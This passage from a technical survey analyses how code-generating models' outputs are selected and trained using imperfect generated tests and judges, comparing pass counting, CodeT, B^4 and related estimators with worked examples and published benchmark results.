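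Pass counting depends mainly on the share of correct checks, while agreement depends mainly on the share of correct outputs. Adding programs to the pool hurts pass counting, but it helps agreement if correct programs are common enough. CodeT, which selects by agreement, still needs some correct tests, because if all the tests are wrong, correct programs pass none of them and their group scores zero.

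The theorem in *B^4* also assumes that incorrect programs pass each test independently, so two of them rarely have the same results on a long list of tests. With 9 correct and 21 incorrect tests and the CodeGen error rates, the condition holds even if only 0.01% of programs are correct. In a real pool, b can be far larger because many programs contain the same bug, so the share of correct programs has to be larger too. The theorem compares the correct group with only one incorrect group at a time, so it doesn't account for the possibility that one of many incorrect groups outscores it by chance.

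Small pools create a different problem for CodeT. With ten programs and a base rate of 0.2, exactly one is correct 27% of the time. If the incorrect programs also all differ, every group has one member, so CodeT gives the same answer as pass counting.

Tests that every program passes can also change CodeT's choice, although they never change a ranking by pass count. Suppose three correct programs pass 5 tests and four programs with a shared bug pass 3. CodeT scores the groups 3 × 5 = 15 and 4 × 3 = 12, so it chooses the correct one. Adding ten tests that every program passes changes the scores to 3 × 15 = 45 and 4 × 13 = 52, so CodeT chooses the buggy group. The more of these tests there are, the closer CodeT comes to choosing the largest group.

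In its original experiments, CodeT raised accuracy on HumanEval from 47.0% for a random choice to 65.8%, using 100 programs per problem from OpenAI's code-davinci-002. Grouping programs by their outputs and choosing from the largest group reached only 55.1%, so the test results added 10.7 percentage points. On the much harder CodeContests, where 0.7% of programs were correct, CodeT reached 2.1% with 1,000 programs per problem.

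### Combining both kinds of evidence

*B^4* proposes a method of the same name that uses the whole pass matrix. The method assumes each group in turn is the correct one, which implies that the tests the group passes are correct and that all other tests and all programs outside the group are incorrect. It then calculates how probable the observed passes and fails would be under each assumption, weights that probability by how plausible the assumption was beforehand, and chooses the group with the highest result.

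The calculation needs e₁, e₀, p and t, none of which the developer knows. B^4 gives each one a prior distribution and averages over it. The result is a product of four Beta functions, which gives the method its name. The priors make low values of e₀ likely and treat all values of e₁ as equally likely. They also favour large groups that pass many tests, much as CodeT does.

The prior on e₀ matters most in cases like the ten-program example. If the two programs with the shared bug were correct, the two tests they fail would have to be wrong. But the other eight programs passed those tests in 8 of 16 runs, and incorrect programs rarely pass incorrect tests. If the single program is correct, the incorrect programs passed incorrect tests in only 2 of 18 runs. With both of B^4's adjustable settings at 10, the single program scores about four times as high as the pair, so B^4 selects the correct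 program and CodeT doesn't. The results of the seven other programs help identify which tests are right, even though those programs are all wrong.

Chen and colleagues compared the three rules in simulations with the CodeGen values, usually with 10 programs and 30 tests, and repeated each experiment 20,000 times. Pass counting got worse with more programs and better with more tests, while CodeT got better with more programs. B^4 did best throughout, and its advantage over CodeT was largest when few programs were correct. The simulations generated data exactly as B^4 assumes, so they test the theory more than they show how the rules perform on real programs.

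They then tested the rules on real programs, using 50 programs and 50 tests per problem, or 100 of each. The next table covers hard problems, where some but fewer than half of the programs were correct. It shows the percentage of these problems on which each rule chose a correct program. The B^4 column shows results for the middle of three settings. APPS is a collection of 5,000 coding problems in three levels of difficulty.

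| Model and benchmark | Random | Pass count | Largest group | CodeT | B^4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen, HumanEval | 13.0 | 11.1 | 21.0 | 31.4 | 40.0 |
| Codex, HumanEval | 19.2 | 43.2 | 27.6 | 54.6 | 56.9 |
| Deepseek-Coder, HumanEval | 24.7 | 33.7 | 35.0 | 30.6 | 31.3 |
| Codex, APPS introductory | 17.6 | 29.5 | 15.9 | 41.6 | 47.6 |
| Codex, APPS competition | 7.0 | 16.2 | 2.5 | 16.0 | 24.0 |

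On the APPS competition problems, only 7% of programs were correct, and choosing from the largest group was much worse than choosing at random. Programs that fail every test also form a group, which may be the largest when problems are this hard. CodeT gives that group a score of zero. When correct programs are common, the ranking of the simple rules can reverse. On the HumanEval problems where Deepseek-Coder wrote both correct and incorrect programs, 65.3% of its programs were correct. Choosing from the largest group gave a correct program 80.4% of the time, compared with 58.2% for pass counting.

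Averaged over all models and benchmarks, B^4's relative improvement over CodeT was 10% to 12% on hard problems and 6% to 7.5% when easier problems were included. These figures may slightly overstate its advantage, because Chen and colleagues chose B^4's settings partly from results on the same benchmarks. B^4 also simplifies inference by treating all programs in a group as correct or incorrect together. This simplification seems harmless, because Cai (2026) found in *When Exact Inference Changes Code Selection* that exact inference changed none of 2,421 selections at the default settings.

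Pass counting and CodeT each score higher on some benchmarks. In Sun and colleagues' GPT-3.5-Turbo experiment, pass counting did better on HumanEval (80.5% against 78.0%) and CodeT did better on MBPP (71.9% against 68.6%). The base rates were nearly the same (68% on HumanEval and 67% on MBPP), but MBPP had more tasks on which the tests favoured incorrect programs. This fits the theory that bad tests hurt pass counting more. On LeetCode problems, pass counting did worse than a random choice for two of three models. For DeepSeek-Coder-V2, it scored 17.1%, against 20.7% for a random choice.

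### Selection rules as estimates of correctness

*A Theoretical Analysis of Test-Driven Code Generation* (Menet, Hersche and colleagues, 2026) explains why popularity and pass counts are related to correctness by treating both as estimates of the probability that a program does what the user wanted. A task description usually leaves some doubt about what the program should do, and a model's samples reflect the probabilities it assigns to the possible behaviours. If 40% of the programs it writes behave in a certain way, that suggests a 40% probability that the user wanted this behaviour. The model's tests reflect the same probabilities, so the share of test suites that a program passes is a second estimate.

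Choosing from the largest group maximises the first estimate, and pass counting maximises a version of the second. CodeT multiplies the two estimates, which gives the same ranking as their geometric mean.

Menet and colleagues call a model *code-test calibrated* if the two estimates agree for every program. For a correct program, the first estimate is p, the share of programs that are correct, and the second is the share of test suites that are correct, which is t if each suite contains one test. A calibrated model would then have p equal to t, but the models in earlier sections often didn't. For CURE-14B, 30% of programs and 82% of tests were correct, so the test-based estimate is a much better guide.

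Menet and colleagues compared the two estimates using ten programs and ten test suites per task, generated with each of three large models on three benchmarks. Pass counting consistently beat agreement. For example, on quantum programming tasks with GPT-OSS-120B, a random program was correct 42.0% of the time, compared with 47.7% for one from the largest group and 54.1% for the one with the highest average share of tests passed. Ten programs provide little data for the estimate based on agreement, but larger pools take a lot of computing time because every program has to run on every test suite. For a version of the quantum benchmark, generating the programs and tests took 12.7 hours, and running the programs took 21.5 hours.

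Agreement rules can also be "hard" or "soft". A hard rule, such as CodeT's, counts two programs as alike only if they get the same result on every test, while a soft rule uses the share of tests on which they agree. Suppose two programs agree on 80% of possible tests and the developer runs ten. The hard measure is 1 with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, and otherwise 0, so it depends heavily on which tests the model wrote. The soft measure is usually between 0.7 and 0.9.

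Menet and colleagues compare the soft and hard measures by signal-to-noise ratio, which they define as an estimate's squared average divided by its variance. In this example, the ratio is 40 for the soft measure and 0.12 for the hard one. They prove that with m test suites, the soft measure's ratio is at least m² times the hard measure's.

A rule can have a high ratio and still be bad at selection. A rule that gave every program the same score would have no noise, but it would be useless. In the paper's measurements, hard pass counting, which gives credit only for passing a whole suite, had a slightly higher rank correlation with correctness than soft pass counting, but soft rules generally chose correct programs more often. With GPT-OSS-120B on the quantum tasks, replacing the hard rule with the soft one raised accuracy from 48.5% to 54.1% for pass counting and from 51.3% to 54.1% for CodeT.

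Soft pass counting also did about as well as B^4 or better. With programs and tests by Qwen3-235B, it chose a correct program on 35.4% of BigCodeBench-Hard tasks, which use many software libraries, compared with 33.2% for B^4. On the quantum tasks the figures were 63.2% and 60.6%, and on LeetCode both were about 25%. B^4's advantage in the 2024 experiments came from older models and pools of 50 or 100 programs. With ten programs, and tests that can split similar programs into separate groups, B^4 has much less agreement to use.

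## Finding out which side of a threshold a check is on

The conditions so far depend on quantities that a developer rarely knows. Whether a passing program is probably right depends on p, TPR and FPR, and whether generated tests favour correct programs depends on t, e₁ and e₀. A developer can estimate these quantities from labelled outputs, meaning outputs that someone has reliably marked correct or incorrect. Without labels, the pass matrix may not show which programs the tests favour, because tests that favour correct programs and tests that favour incorrect ones can produce the same matrix. Methods that seem to work without labels rely on an extra assumption or a little trusted information.

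### Estimating the base rate from the pass rate

Suppose a developer knows a check's error rates and wants to know the base rate. The observed pass rate is p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR, which equals FPR + p × J. Solving for p gives the *Rogan–Gladen correction*, named after a 1978 paper on medical screening:

p = (observed pass rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

If 12% of programs pass the example test (TPR 0.9, FPR 0.1), then p is 0.02/0.8, or 0.025. Suppose the developer's estimate of FPR has a standard error of 0.02. If the true FPR were 0.12, then 12% of programs would pass even if none were correct, and if it were 0.08, p would be 0.049. The estimate of p is therefore about 0.025 ± 0.024, which the developer can't distinguish from zero.

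For small errors,

error in p ≈ (1 − p)/J × error in FPR

An error in TPR is multiplied by p/J instead, so it has little effect when correct outputs are rare. Both factors grow as J shrinks. At a base rate of 0.1, an error of 0.02 in FPR moves the estimate by about 0.02 for the example test, 0.04 for the average MATH-500 judge (J = 0.42), and 0.36 for a check with a TPR of 0.55 and an FPR of 0.50 (J = 0.05).

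Several recent papers apply the correction to language models used as judges. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) adds a confidence interval and a way to choose the labelled sample adaptively to shorten the interval. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives how the estimate varies in large samples, assuming J isn't zero. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) states that the correction assumes J is positive. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) states that when J is small, the correction becomes unstable and its intervals can widen sharply.

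The correction can also be a poor use of labels. Measuring an FPR of 0.1 with a standard error of 0.02 takes about 225 labelled wrong programs. Labelling 225 randomly chosen programs and counting the correct ones would estimate p with a standard error of about 0.010, less than half as large. The correction seems most useful when someone has already measured the error rates and they still apply.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* notes that one set of measured rates could serve for several models if the judge treats them all alike, but assuming this is risky. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, one judge accepted 32% of a weak model's wrong mathematics answers and 83% of a strong model's. If it also accepted 95% of correct answers, and half of the strong model's answers were right, 89% of that model's answers would pass. A correction that used the weak model's rate would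 then estimate the base rate at 90% instead of 50%.

The same paper considers another estimator, PPI++, that doesn't divide by J:

estimate = share correct among labelled outputs + λ × (pass rate of the other outputs − pass rate of labelled outputs)

If the labelled sample contains unusually many passing outputs, the second term lowers the estimate. The weight λ is set to minimize the estimate's variance. For a useless check, the best λ is zero, which leaves the plain count. With the example test and plenty of unlabelled outputs, the second term cuts the variance by 64% at a base rate of 0.5 but only 15% at 0.025.

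A developer who only wants to know whether to trust a pass doesn't need to know p. In the example, the correction implies a precision of 19%, but if FPR were two standard errors lower, at 0.06, precision would be 54%. The developer therefore can't quite rule out that most passing programs are correct. Labelling 50 of the passing programs would measure precision directly, with a standard error of about six percentage points, and would almost certainly show whether most of them are correct.

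### Planning from a labelled pilot

Developers often have to choose among several models, numbers of samples and ways of checking. SPLIT, Iyengar's October 2026 method, bases this choice on a pilot, typically with 8 to 64 outputs for each calibration task. Each output needs a correctness label and the check's verdict or score.

SPLIT uses the pilot to estimate how difficulty varies between tasks, how often different models fail on the same tasks, and how often the check makes each kind of error. If the check is a language model, it also estimates how strongly repeated calls agree. It puts these estimates into a general version of the S_N formula to predict the success rate of every option that fits the budget, then picks the option with the highest rate.

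Iyengar calibrated the method on half of the tasks in each benchmark, usually with 32 outputs per task, and tested its choices on the other half. The next table shows how many percentage points each rule fell below the best choice in hindsight, averaged over budgets. The check is simulated in the first two rows.

| Setting | SPLIT | SPLIT, assuming independent errors | Always the strongest model | Most accurate model for its cost |
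|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, simulated check | 0.54 | 1.69 | 12.35 | 19.81 |
| CodeContests, simulated check | 0.82 | 1.01 | 0.99 | 5.31 |
| CodeContests, public tests | 0.62 | 1.46 | 0.94 | 3.74 |

Across all the experiments, including those with language-model judges and software agents, SPLIT came within 0.02 to 0.8 points of the best choice. Every fixed rule fell at least 2.5 points short in at least one experiment. "Always the strongest model" did badly on MATH because small budgets were too small for even one answer from the 70-billion-parameter model. At one such budget, SPLIT drew three answers from the 8-billion-parameter model and solved 36% of the problems. On CodeContests with public tests, SPLIT's advantage over the strongest model was small enough to be due to chance.

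These choices were good even though the forecasts were fairly poor. On MATH, the largest forecasting error among the options averaged 11.1 points, but the chosen option was only 0.54 points below the best. Iyengar proves that this gap can't exceed the difference between the forecasting errors for the chosen option and the best one. If every forecast is eight points too high, for example, the ranking is still right. Much of the error was shared across options in this way because one half of the tasks was harder than the other.

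A pilot can still require many labels. Using half of the 128 MATH problems, with 32 answers each, takes 2,048 labelled answers per model. Labelling that many is easy on a benchmark with reference answers, but not when an expert has to read every output. The pilot also has to resemble the real use. Iyengar used a small pilot of the oldest software agents to forecast how many issues a larger pool could resolve, and the forecasts were far too low because later agents were much stronger.

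### Two explanations for the same pass matrix

Now suppose there are no labels, and the task is to "return the second-largest number in a list". Some programs and tests count repeated numbers separately, so their answer for [5, 5, 3] is 5. The others count only distinct values, so their answer is 3.

| Program | [5,5,3] → 5 | [2,7,7] → 7 | [9,4,9] → 9 | [5,5,3] → 3 | [2,7,7] → 2 | [9,4,9] → 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
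| A (counts repeats) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B (counts repeats) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C (distinct values) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| D (distinct values) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the user wants repeats to count, A and B are correct, and so are the tests they pass. If the user wants distinct values, C, D and the other three tests are correct. The matrix of ones and zeros is the same either way, so a method that uses only the matrix must make the same choice in both cases and will be wrong in one of them. Choosing at random is right half the time in each case, and no such method can do better in both.

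Unequal groups don't solve the problem. Suppose 70% of the programs and 60% of the tests count repeats. Both explanations still fit perfectly:

| | User wants repeats to count | User wants distinct values |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate (p) | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Share of correct tests (t) | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Minimum share of correct tests (t*) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Margin (J) | 0.2 | −0.2 |

Pass counting and choosing the largest group both pick a program that counts repeats. That choice is correct if most programs and tests follow the user's meaning, but the matrix contains no evidence that they do. More programs and tests from the same model would measure the 70% and 60% more precisely, but would not show which column is true.

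The leave-one-out method of Sun and colleagues can't avoid this either. Swapping the labels "correct" and "incorrect" reverses the signs of both a test's discriminative power, δ, and A − 1/2, which measures how well the other tests rank the programs. Their product, and so the method's result, stays the same.

The problem can arise without two neat groups. In *When Exact Inference Changes Code Selection*, Cai constructs two situations that produce the same statistics for any number of programs. There are only two tests, and 97% of programs pass both, 1% pass neither, and 1% pass each test alone. Here are the two situations, with rounded numbers:

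| | Tests correct | Tests wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Share of programs that are correct | 96% | 1% |
| Results of a correct program | passes both | fails both |
| Chance that an incorrect program passes each test | 50% | 99% |

So the same pass rates can occur whether almost every program is right or almost every program is wrong. Cai proves that any selection rule's success rates in these two situations add up to at most 99%, so a rule that nearly always succeeds in one must nearly always fail in the other.

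B^4, the method that combines pass counts with agreement, avoids this ambiguity by assuming that incorrect programs rarely pass incorrect tests, which makes the second situation very unlikely from the start. This assumption is often reasonable, but it fails when programs and tests are based on the same misreading of the task.

### Estimating error rates without a reference

The Dawid–Skene model, a statistical model from 1979, addresses this problem. In it, several observers classify the same items, and nobody knows the true classes. The usual method guesses the classes, estimates each observer's error rates from that guess, uses those rates to improve the guess, and repeats. Sun and colleagues note that each generated test acts like one of these noisy observers.

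This can work only if the check results provide at least as many independent numbers as there are unknowns. With k pass/fail checks, there are 2ᵏ possible patterns of results, whose frequencies give 2ᵏ − 1 independent numbers. The unknowns are a TPR and an FPR for each check plus the base rate, or 2k + 1 in total.

| Checks | Known frequencies | Unknowns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 |
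| 3 | 7 | 7 |

A single pool therefore needs at least three checks, and their errors must be independent given whether the output is correct. In 1980, Hui and Walter showed that two checks are enough with two pools that have different base rates, provided each check has the same error rates in both pools. There are then six frequencies and six unknowns. A pool of easy programming tasks and a pool of hard ones would often not meet the condition of equal error rates.

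Even with enough frequencies, two solutions remain. Suppose two checks both have a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.1, and the base rates in the two pools are 0.1 and 0.5. A TPR of 0.1, an FPR of 0.9, and base rates of 0.9 and 0.5 would produce the same frequencies. The usual remedy is to assume that the checks are better than chance.

Assuming that a medical test is better than chance is hardly controversial when there is laboratory evidence behind it. But for a pool of generated tests, being better than chance on average means having a positive margin, which under the earlier assumptions means t > t*. The developer would have to assume what they were using the analysis to find out.

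### Assuming that the tests are good on average

Sun and colleagues make such an assumption explicitly. They require the average discriminative power of the m tests for a task to exceed

2 × √(ln 2 / m)

The average has to be far enough above zero that leaving out any one test can't reverse the ranking. Many individual tests can be misleading if the others make up for them.

The required average is 0.07 with 500 tests but 0.42 with 16. In the CodeGen example, the average is 0.11, so a developer would need about 230 tests to meet the requirement. Meeting it is sufficient for the proof, but the method can also work in smaller pools that don't meet it.

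They then used benchmark labels to check how often the assumption held for programs and tests written by GPT-3.5-Turbo. They left out tasks where all programs were correct or all were incorrect, and tests that every program passed or every program failed.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Assumption holds | Lowest task average |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 118 | 83.1% | −0.42 |
| HumanEval+ | 123 | 82.1% | −0.42 |
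| MBPP | 239 | 71.1% | −0.90 |

The assumption failed on 69 of the MBPP tasks. The average was zero or negative on the 52 mentioned earlier, and positive but too small on the other 17. At an average of −0.90, nearly every test favours incorrect programs. Someone without labels couldn't identify the 69 tasks.

One of their two ways of weighting tests applies a fixed formula, and the other repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the most heavily weighted tests agree with each other. On the 52 MBPP tasks with a zero or negative average, the fixed formula chose a correct program 9 times and the repeated adjustment did so 16 times. On the 14 tasks with the lowest averages, no method chose a correct program more than once.

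Repeated adjustment helps in a constructed example with eight programs, three of them correct, and ten tests whose average discriminative power is only 0.04. Pass counting ranks a correct program above an incorrect one 60% of the time, and the fixed formula does so 77% of the time. Repeated adjustment shifts weight away from four strongly misleading tests and ranks every correct program above every incorrect one. But if the other five programs were the correct ones, the same matrix of test results would produce the same ranking, which would put every correct program below every incorrect one.

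Adjusting the weights can also make selection worse on real tasks. On LeetCode problems with programs and tests written by Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, repeatedly adjusting the weights chose a correct program 21.5% of the time, compared with 23.3% for pass counting and 28.1% for the fixed formula.

### Anchoring on a few trusted examples

BACE, Silva and Perera's system for revising programs and tests together, always treats the one to three worked examples in a problem statement as certainly correct, so they serve as *anchors*.

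A program that fails an anchor gets a zero probability of being correct. Without a learning rate that slows the updates, passing an anchor would multiply the program's odds of being correct by five. New programs start at a probability of 0.2, so passing three anchors would raise it to 0.97.

The anchors affect the generated tests through the programs' probabilities of being correct. With BACE's settings, a pass raises a test's probability only if the program that passed has a probability above about 0.05. A pass by a program that is certainly correct multiplies the test's odds by ten, while a pass by a program that has failed an anchor multiplies them by 0.8. In each round, BACE updates the programs from the anchors, then the tests from the programs, and then the programs from the generated tests. The last step uses the tests' probabilities from the start of the round, so a program and a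 test can't immediately reinforce each other.

In the second-largest-number task, the anchor [5, 5, 3] → 3 would eliminate programs A and B and lower the probability of the tests that only they pass. All four programs pass the anchor [4, 8, 6] → 6, so it would not separate the readings. An anchor helps only if the rival groups give different outputs for its input, and problem statements often use simple examples, which may not separate them.

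A developer who can ask the user a question could therefore look for an input on which large groups of programs give different outputs, and ask for the right one. BACE also looks for such inputs, but without asking anyone. When two programs that have behaved identically so far differ on a new input, it adds a test for each output, and at least one of these tests must be wrong. If both programs have passed every anchor, the choice between them depends on the other programs and tests.

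Silva and Perera also tested parts of the system on the 37 hard LiveCodeBench problems mentioned earlier:

| Method | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Ask for one program | 26.1% |
| Revise programs using anchors only | 41.4% |
| Also use a fixed set of generated tests | 44.1% |
| Revise the generated tests too | 49.6% |

Most of the gain came when programs were revised using only the anchors. The changes from later steps are within the variation between runs, which has standard deviations of 4 to 8 points. The experiment doesn't show how much the anchors contributed, because no version revised programs without them. Silva and Perera leave that test to future work.

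### Calibrating the assumptions on ten problems

A small labelled set can also correct a method's assumptions about a model's typical errors. In *ZeroCoder*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write both programs and tests, using a selection rule to decide which programs were probably correct. They found that fixed rules could become less accurate as the model's programs and tests changed during training, which they call *selector drift*.

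To address this, an optional version of B^4 uses ten problems with reference solutions and tests. Before each training step, the current model writes new programs and tests for these problems. The system then tries 80 combinations of B^4's two main settings, which express how rarely incorrect programs pass incorrect tests and how strongly to favour large groups. It keeps the combination that chooses a correct program most often. This took only 2% of the training time.

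The next table shows each model's average score on code-writing benchmarks. The fixed-rule column gives the best result from any fixed rule without labels, and the last column gives the result of training with reference solutions and tests for every problem.

| Model | Before training | Best fixed rule | Recalibrated B^4 | Full labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 18.0 | 20.2 | 21.1 | 21.6 |
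| Qwen3-4B | 30.4 | 34.6 | 35.8 | 35.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 34.7 | 39.8 | 42.2 | 43.2 |

Recalibration performed nearly as well as full labels, but it beat the best fixed rule by only 0.9 to 2.4 points, which may be partly chance. With the 7-billion-parameter model, the best fixed rule's score fell from 39.8 to 37.1 when Fan and colleagues added the ten labelled problems to its training data, which should, if anything, have helped. But a developer would not know in advance which fixed rule was best.

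Ten problems are too few to measure accuracy precisely, because each one moves the score by ten percentage points. They are enough to rule out settings that clearly don't suit the model, and sets of 50 or 100 problems did about equally well. The labels also don't show which reading of a new task is right. If the model misreads that task in both its programs and its tests, well-calibrated settings can still favour the wrong group. An anchor for that task might expose the misreading.

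### More exact calculation

Calculating more carefully from the same matrix doesn't seem to help. B^4 takes a shortcut by treating programs with identical results as all correct or all incorrect, but replacing this with Cai's exact calculation changed none of 2,421 selections at the default settings.

Cai then fixed the plan for a new test before looking at the data, 1,345 final pass matrices from CoSPlay, the system that improves programs and tests in rounds. Again, none of the 4,035 selections changed. A proof that the exact calculation can raise one group's score relative to another's by at most about 2.5%, in a pool of ten programs at the default settings, helps explain this.

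Less typical settings did sometimes change the choice. Across 80 combinations of settings, the set of top-scoring programs differed in 85 of 107,600 comparisons on the CoSPlay data. On the available held-out tests, the exact calculation did better in four of these, worse in five, and equally well in the other 76.

The calculation is exact only if B^4's assumptions hold, and real programs may violate them. In 156 of the CoSPlay matrices, at least two programs passed all the available held-out tests but had different results on the generated ones. If these programs were all correct, this would contradict the assumption that correct programs behave identically, but there were few held-out tests, so some of the programs may have been wrong. In another 774 matrices, none of the 16 programs passed the held-out tests, so there was probably no correct program to select.

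## Training a model on the verdicts of a noisy check

Developers also use checks to train models. In *filtering*, they train a model to imitate only the outputs that pass. In *reinforcement learning*, the model keeps producing outputs, and training makes those that pass more likely and those that fail less likely. How well filtering works depends on the check's precision, and therefore on the base rate. If the check errs at random, the success of reinforcement learning depends first on whether the check's margin J is positive.

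### Keeping only the outputs that pass

With the example test, half of the training data would be wrong at a base rate of 0.1, and 84% at 0.02. Whether such data helps depends on how good the model already is. If a model ends up right exactly as often as the data it imitates, data that is half correct would improve a model that solves 10% of tasks and harm one that solves 70%.

This danger is smaller when a model filters its own outputs, because precision exceeds the base rate whenever J is positive. If the error rates stayed the same, each round of filtering and training would improve the odds as much as an extra independent check, so three rounds would raise the share of correct programs from 10% to 98.8%.

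Real models don't copy their data this faithfully. In *Verification Limits Code LLM Training*, Gureja, Tommasone and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on each of two sets of solutions to the same problems. Solutions in one set passed 85% of their tests on average, and those in the other passed 5%. Training on the better set raised accuracy by only three percentage points over training on the worse one, so the model must have learned a fair amount from bad programs too.

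The amount of data also matters. Rao and colleagues replaced 20% of the reference answers in a set of mathematics problems with "0", then trained Llama-3.1-8B for four rounds to prefer its passing answers to its failing ones. With 16 attempts per problem, the model produced an answer matching a false reference in 28.1% of cases, and with two attempts, in 4.3%. But final accuracy was higher with 16 attempts (19.1%) than with two (12.7%). Rao and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy to a lack of usable examples, since two attempts gave only a quarter as many training pairs.

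### Relaxing the all-tests-must-pass rule

When a model writes the tests, the usual rule of keeping only programs that pass every test discards many correct programs. Suppose a problem has ten tests, each with a 90% chance of being correct, and incorrect programs pass 10% of incorrect tests. The table compares demanding tests, where incorrect programs pass 20% of correct tests, with weak tests, where they pass 90%.

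| Program | Passes all ten | Passes at least seven |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 35% | 99% |
| Incorrect, demanding tests | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| Incorrect, weak tests | 14% | 91% |

The relaxed rule keeps nearly three times as many correct programs and almost no incorrect ones when the tests are demanding, but it lowers precision from 72% to 52% when the tests are weak and the base rate is 0.5.

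Gureja and colleagues found a similar pattern when they selected training programs by the share of tests each one passed. Requiring 60% to 80% of tests to pass generally worked better than requiring all of them. DeepSeek-V3 wrote the problems, tests and solutions, and every training run used 70,000 programs, regardless of the share required. On LBPP, a fairly hard programming benchmark, lowering the requirement to 70% raised accuracy by about one point when the tests targeted edge cases and lowered it by half a point when they were simple.

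Part of the benefit may come from which problems the check keeps, not just which solutions. Requiring two tests instead of one improved accuracy by three points, but requiring three or four made it worse and removed hard problems disproportionately. In a separate comparison, training data with more hard problems gave accuracy six points higher than data with more easy ones.

Reviewers audited 300 Python samples and found both kinds of error. They judged 53.6% of the generated tests correct but incomplete, and 21% both correct and complete. Of the programs that failed the generated tests, 49% passed tests written by junior experts.

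### Why reinforcement learning depends on J

In reinforcement learning with a pass/fail check, an output earns a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. If a share p of the model's outputs is correct, the average reward is

p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR = FPR + J × p

Raising the share of correct outputs by one percentage point therefore raises the average reward by J points. If the check's errors are random, meaning that they depend only on whether an output is correct, the FPR term is the same whatever the model does. Random errors shrink the incentive to be correct but reverse it only if J is negative.

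This holds even at a base rate of 0.02, where most passing programs are wrong. A wrong program may receive a reward, but the average reward is 0.1 for wrong programs and 0.9 for correct ones.

The base rate returns through a common step in training. *GRPO*, a widely used algorithm, samples a group of outputs for each task, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. In a large group, the average is the observed pass rate q = FPR + J × p, and the standard deviation is √(q(1 − q)). A correct output's average score is (TPR − q)/√(q(1 − q)), and an incorrect one's is (FPR − q)/√(q(1 − q)). The gap between them, which Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) derive in *Rate or Fate?*, is

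J / √(q(1 − q))

The next table shows this gap for a perfect check and three checks with J = 0.8. The example test makes both kinds of error, while the other two each make only one kind.

| Base rate | Perfect check | Example test | False passes only (20%) | False fails only (20%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 7.1 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 6.4 |
| 0.1 | 3.3 | 2.1 | 1.8 | 2.9 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
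| 0.9 | 3.3 | 2.1 | 2.9 | 1.8 |

At a base rate of 0.02, the example test gives only 35% of the gap that a perfect check would, although its J is 0.8. False passes do more damage than false fails when correct outputs are rare, and less when they are common. (The rows don't show which base rate is best for learning, because correct outputs must also appear often enough for training to reinforce them.)

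Small groups are noisier. With eight programs per group and a base rate of 0.02, 85% of groups contain no correct program. A perfect check would fail every program in such a group, so the group would have no effect on training. The example test passes at least one wrong program in 57% of these groups, and training then reinforces the wrong programs that passed. These mistakes cancel over many groups only if they are random.

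### Testing the boundary at J = 0

Rad and colleagues predict that accuracy will rise towards 100% if J is positive, stay the same if J is zero, and fall towards zero if J is negative. They tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems and flipping the results of the unit tests at random. Each row below is an average of five runs. The model solved 12.8% of the validation problems before training.

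| J | False passes | False fails | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The results agree with the predicted boundary. At J = 0.3, false passes also do more harm than false fails, as the gap formula predicts for a model that is usually wrong. Rad and colleagues link this to their analysis of late training, but that analysis implies the opposite, that false fails slow learning more once nearly all outputs are correct.

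Other experiments show less clearly which error does more harm. In *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026), which used a 1.5-billion-parameter model and three runs per setting, 10% false passes lowered GRPO's average score from 48.4 to 46.8, and 10% false fails lowered it to 47.8. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) tested 25 combinations of false-pass and false-fail rates between 5% and 50% on programming tasks. The peak test score fell below 0.86 in only four of them, all with J at or below 0.2. Ten pairs of combinations had the same two rates swapped, and the one with more false fails did better in six pairs and worse in three. All of this paper's runs used the same random seed, and it warns against inferring a general preference for either error from them.

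Hou used the same degraded checks for training as for selecting among 32 answers. With accurate verdicts, 80 steps of training raised a one-billion-parameter model's accuracy on GSM8K from 18.3% to 44.4%. With 10% of verdicts flipped, two runs reached 42.1% and 45.9%, so training kept roughly all of its gain, whereas selection kept 57%. With 30% flipped, two runs kept 61% and 83% of the gain, measured after 60 steps on a different set of questions. Hou flipped passes and fails at the same rate, so the experiment doesn't show whether false passes or false fails are worse.

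Training tolerates random errors better than selection does, plausibly because it averages over many outputs. Hou also argues that GRPO's normalisation exactly cancels the expected effect of the flips, which seems wrong. Flips shrink the gap in average reward between correct and incorrect outputs, but they also add variance, which increases the standard deviation that the normalisation divides by. At Hou's starting accuracy, 10% flips leave about 72% of the original gap after normalisation. The reduction may have been too small to notice in two runs.

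### Whether random errors lower the final accuracy

Rad and colleagues summarize their theory as "rate, not fate", meaning that random errors slow learning but don't change where it ends. Their experiment can't confirm this because it stopped after 1,410 steps, when accuracy was still lower for the noisier checks. The theory also leaves out a *KL penalty*, which many developers add to stop the model from moving too far from its starting point.

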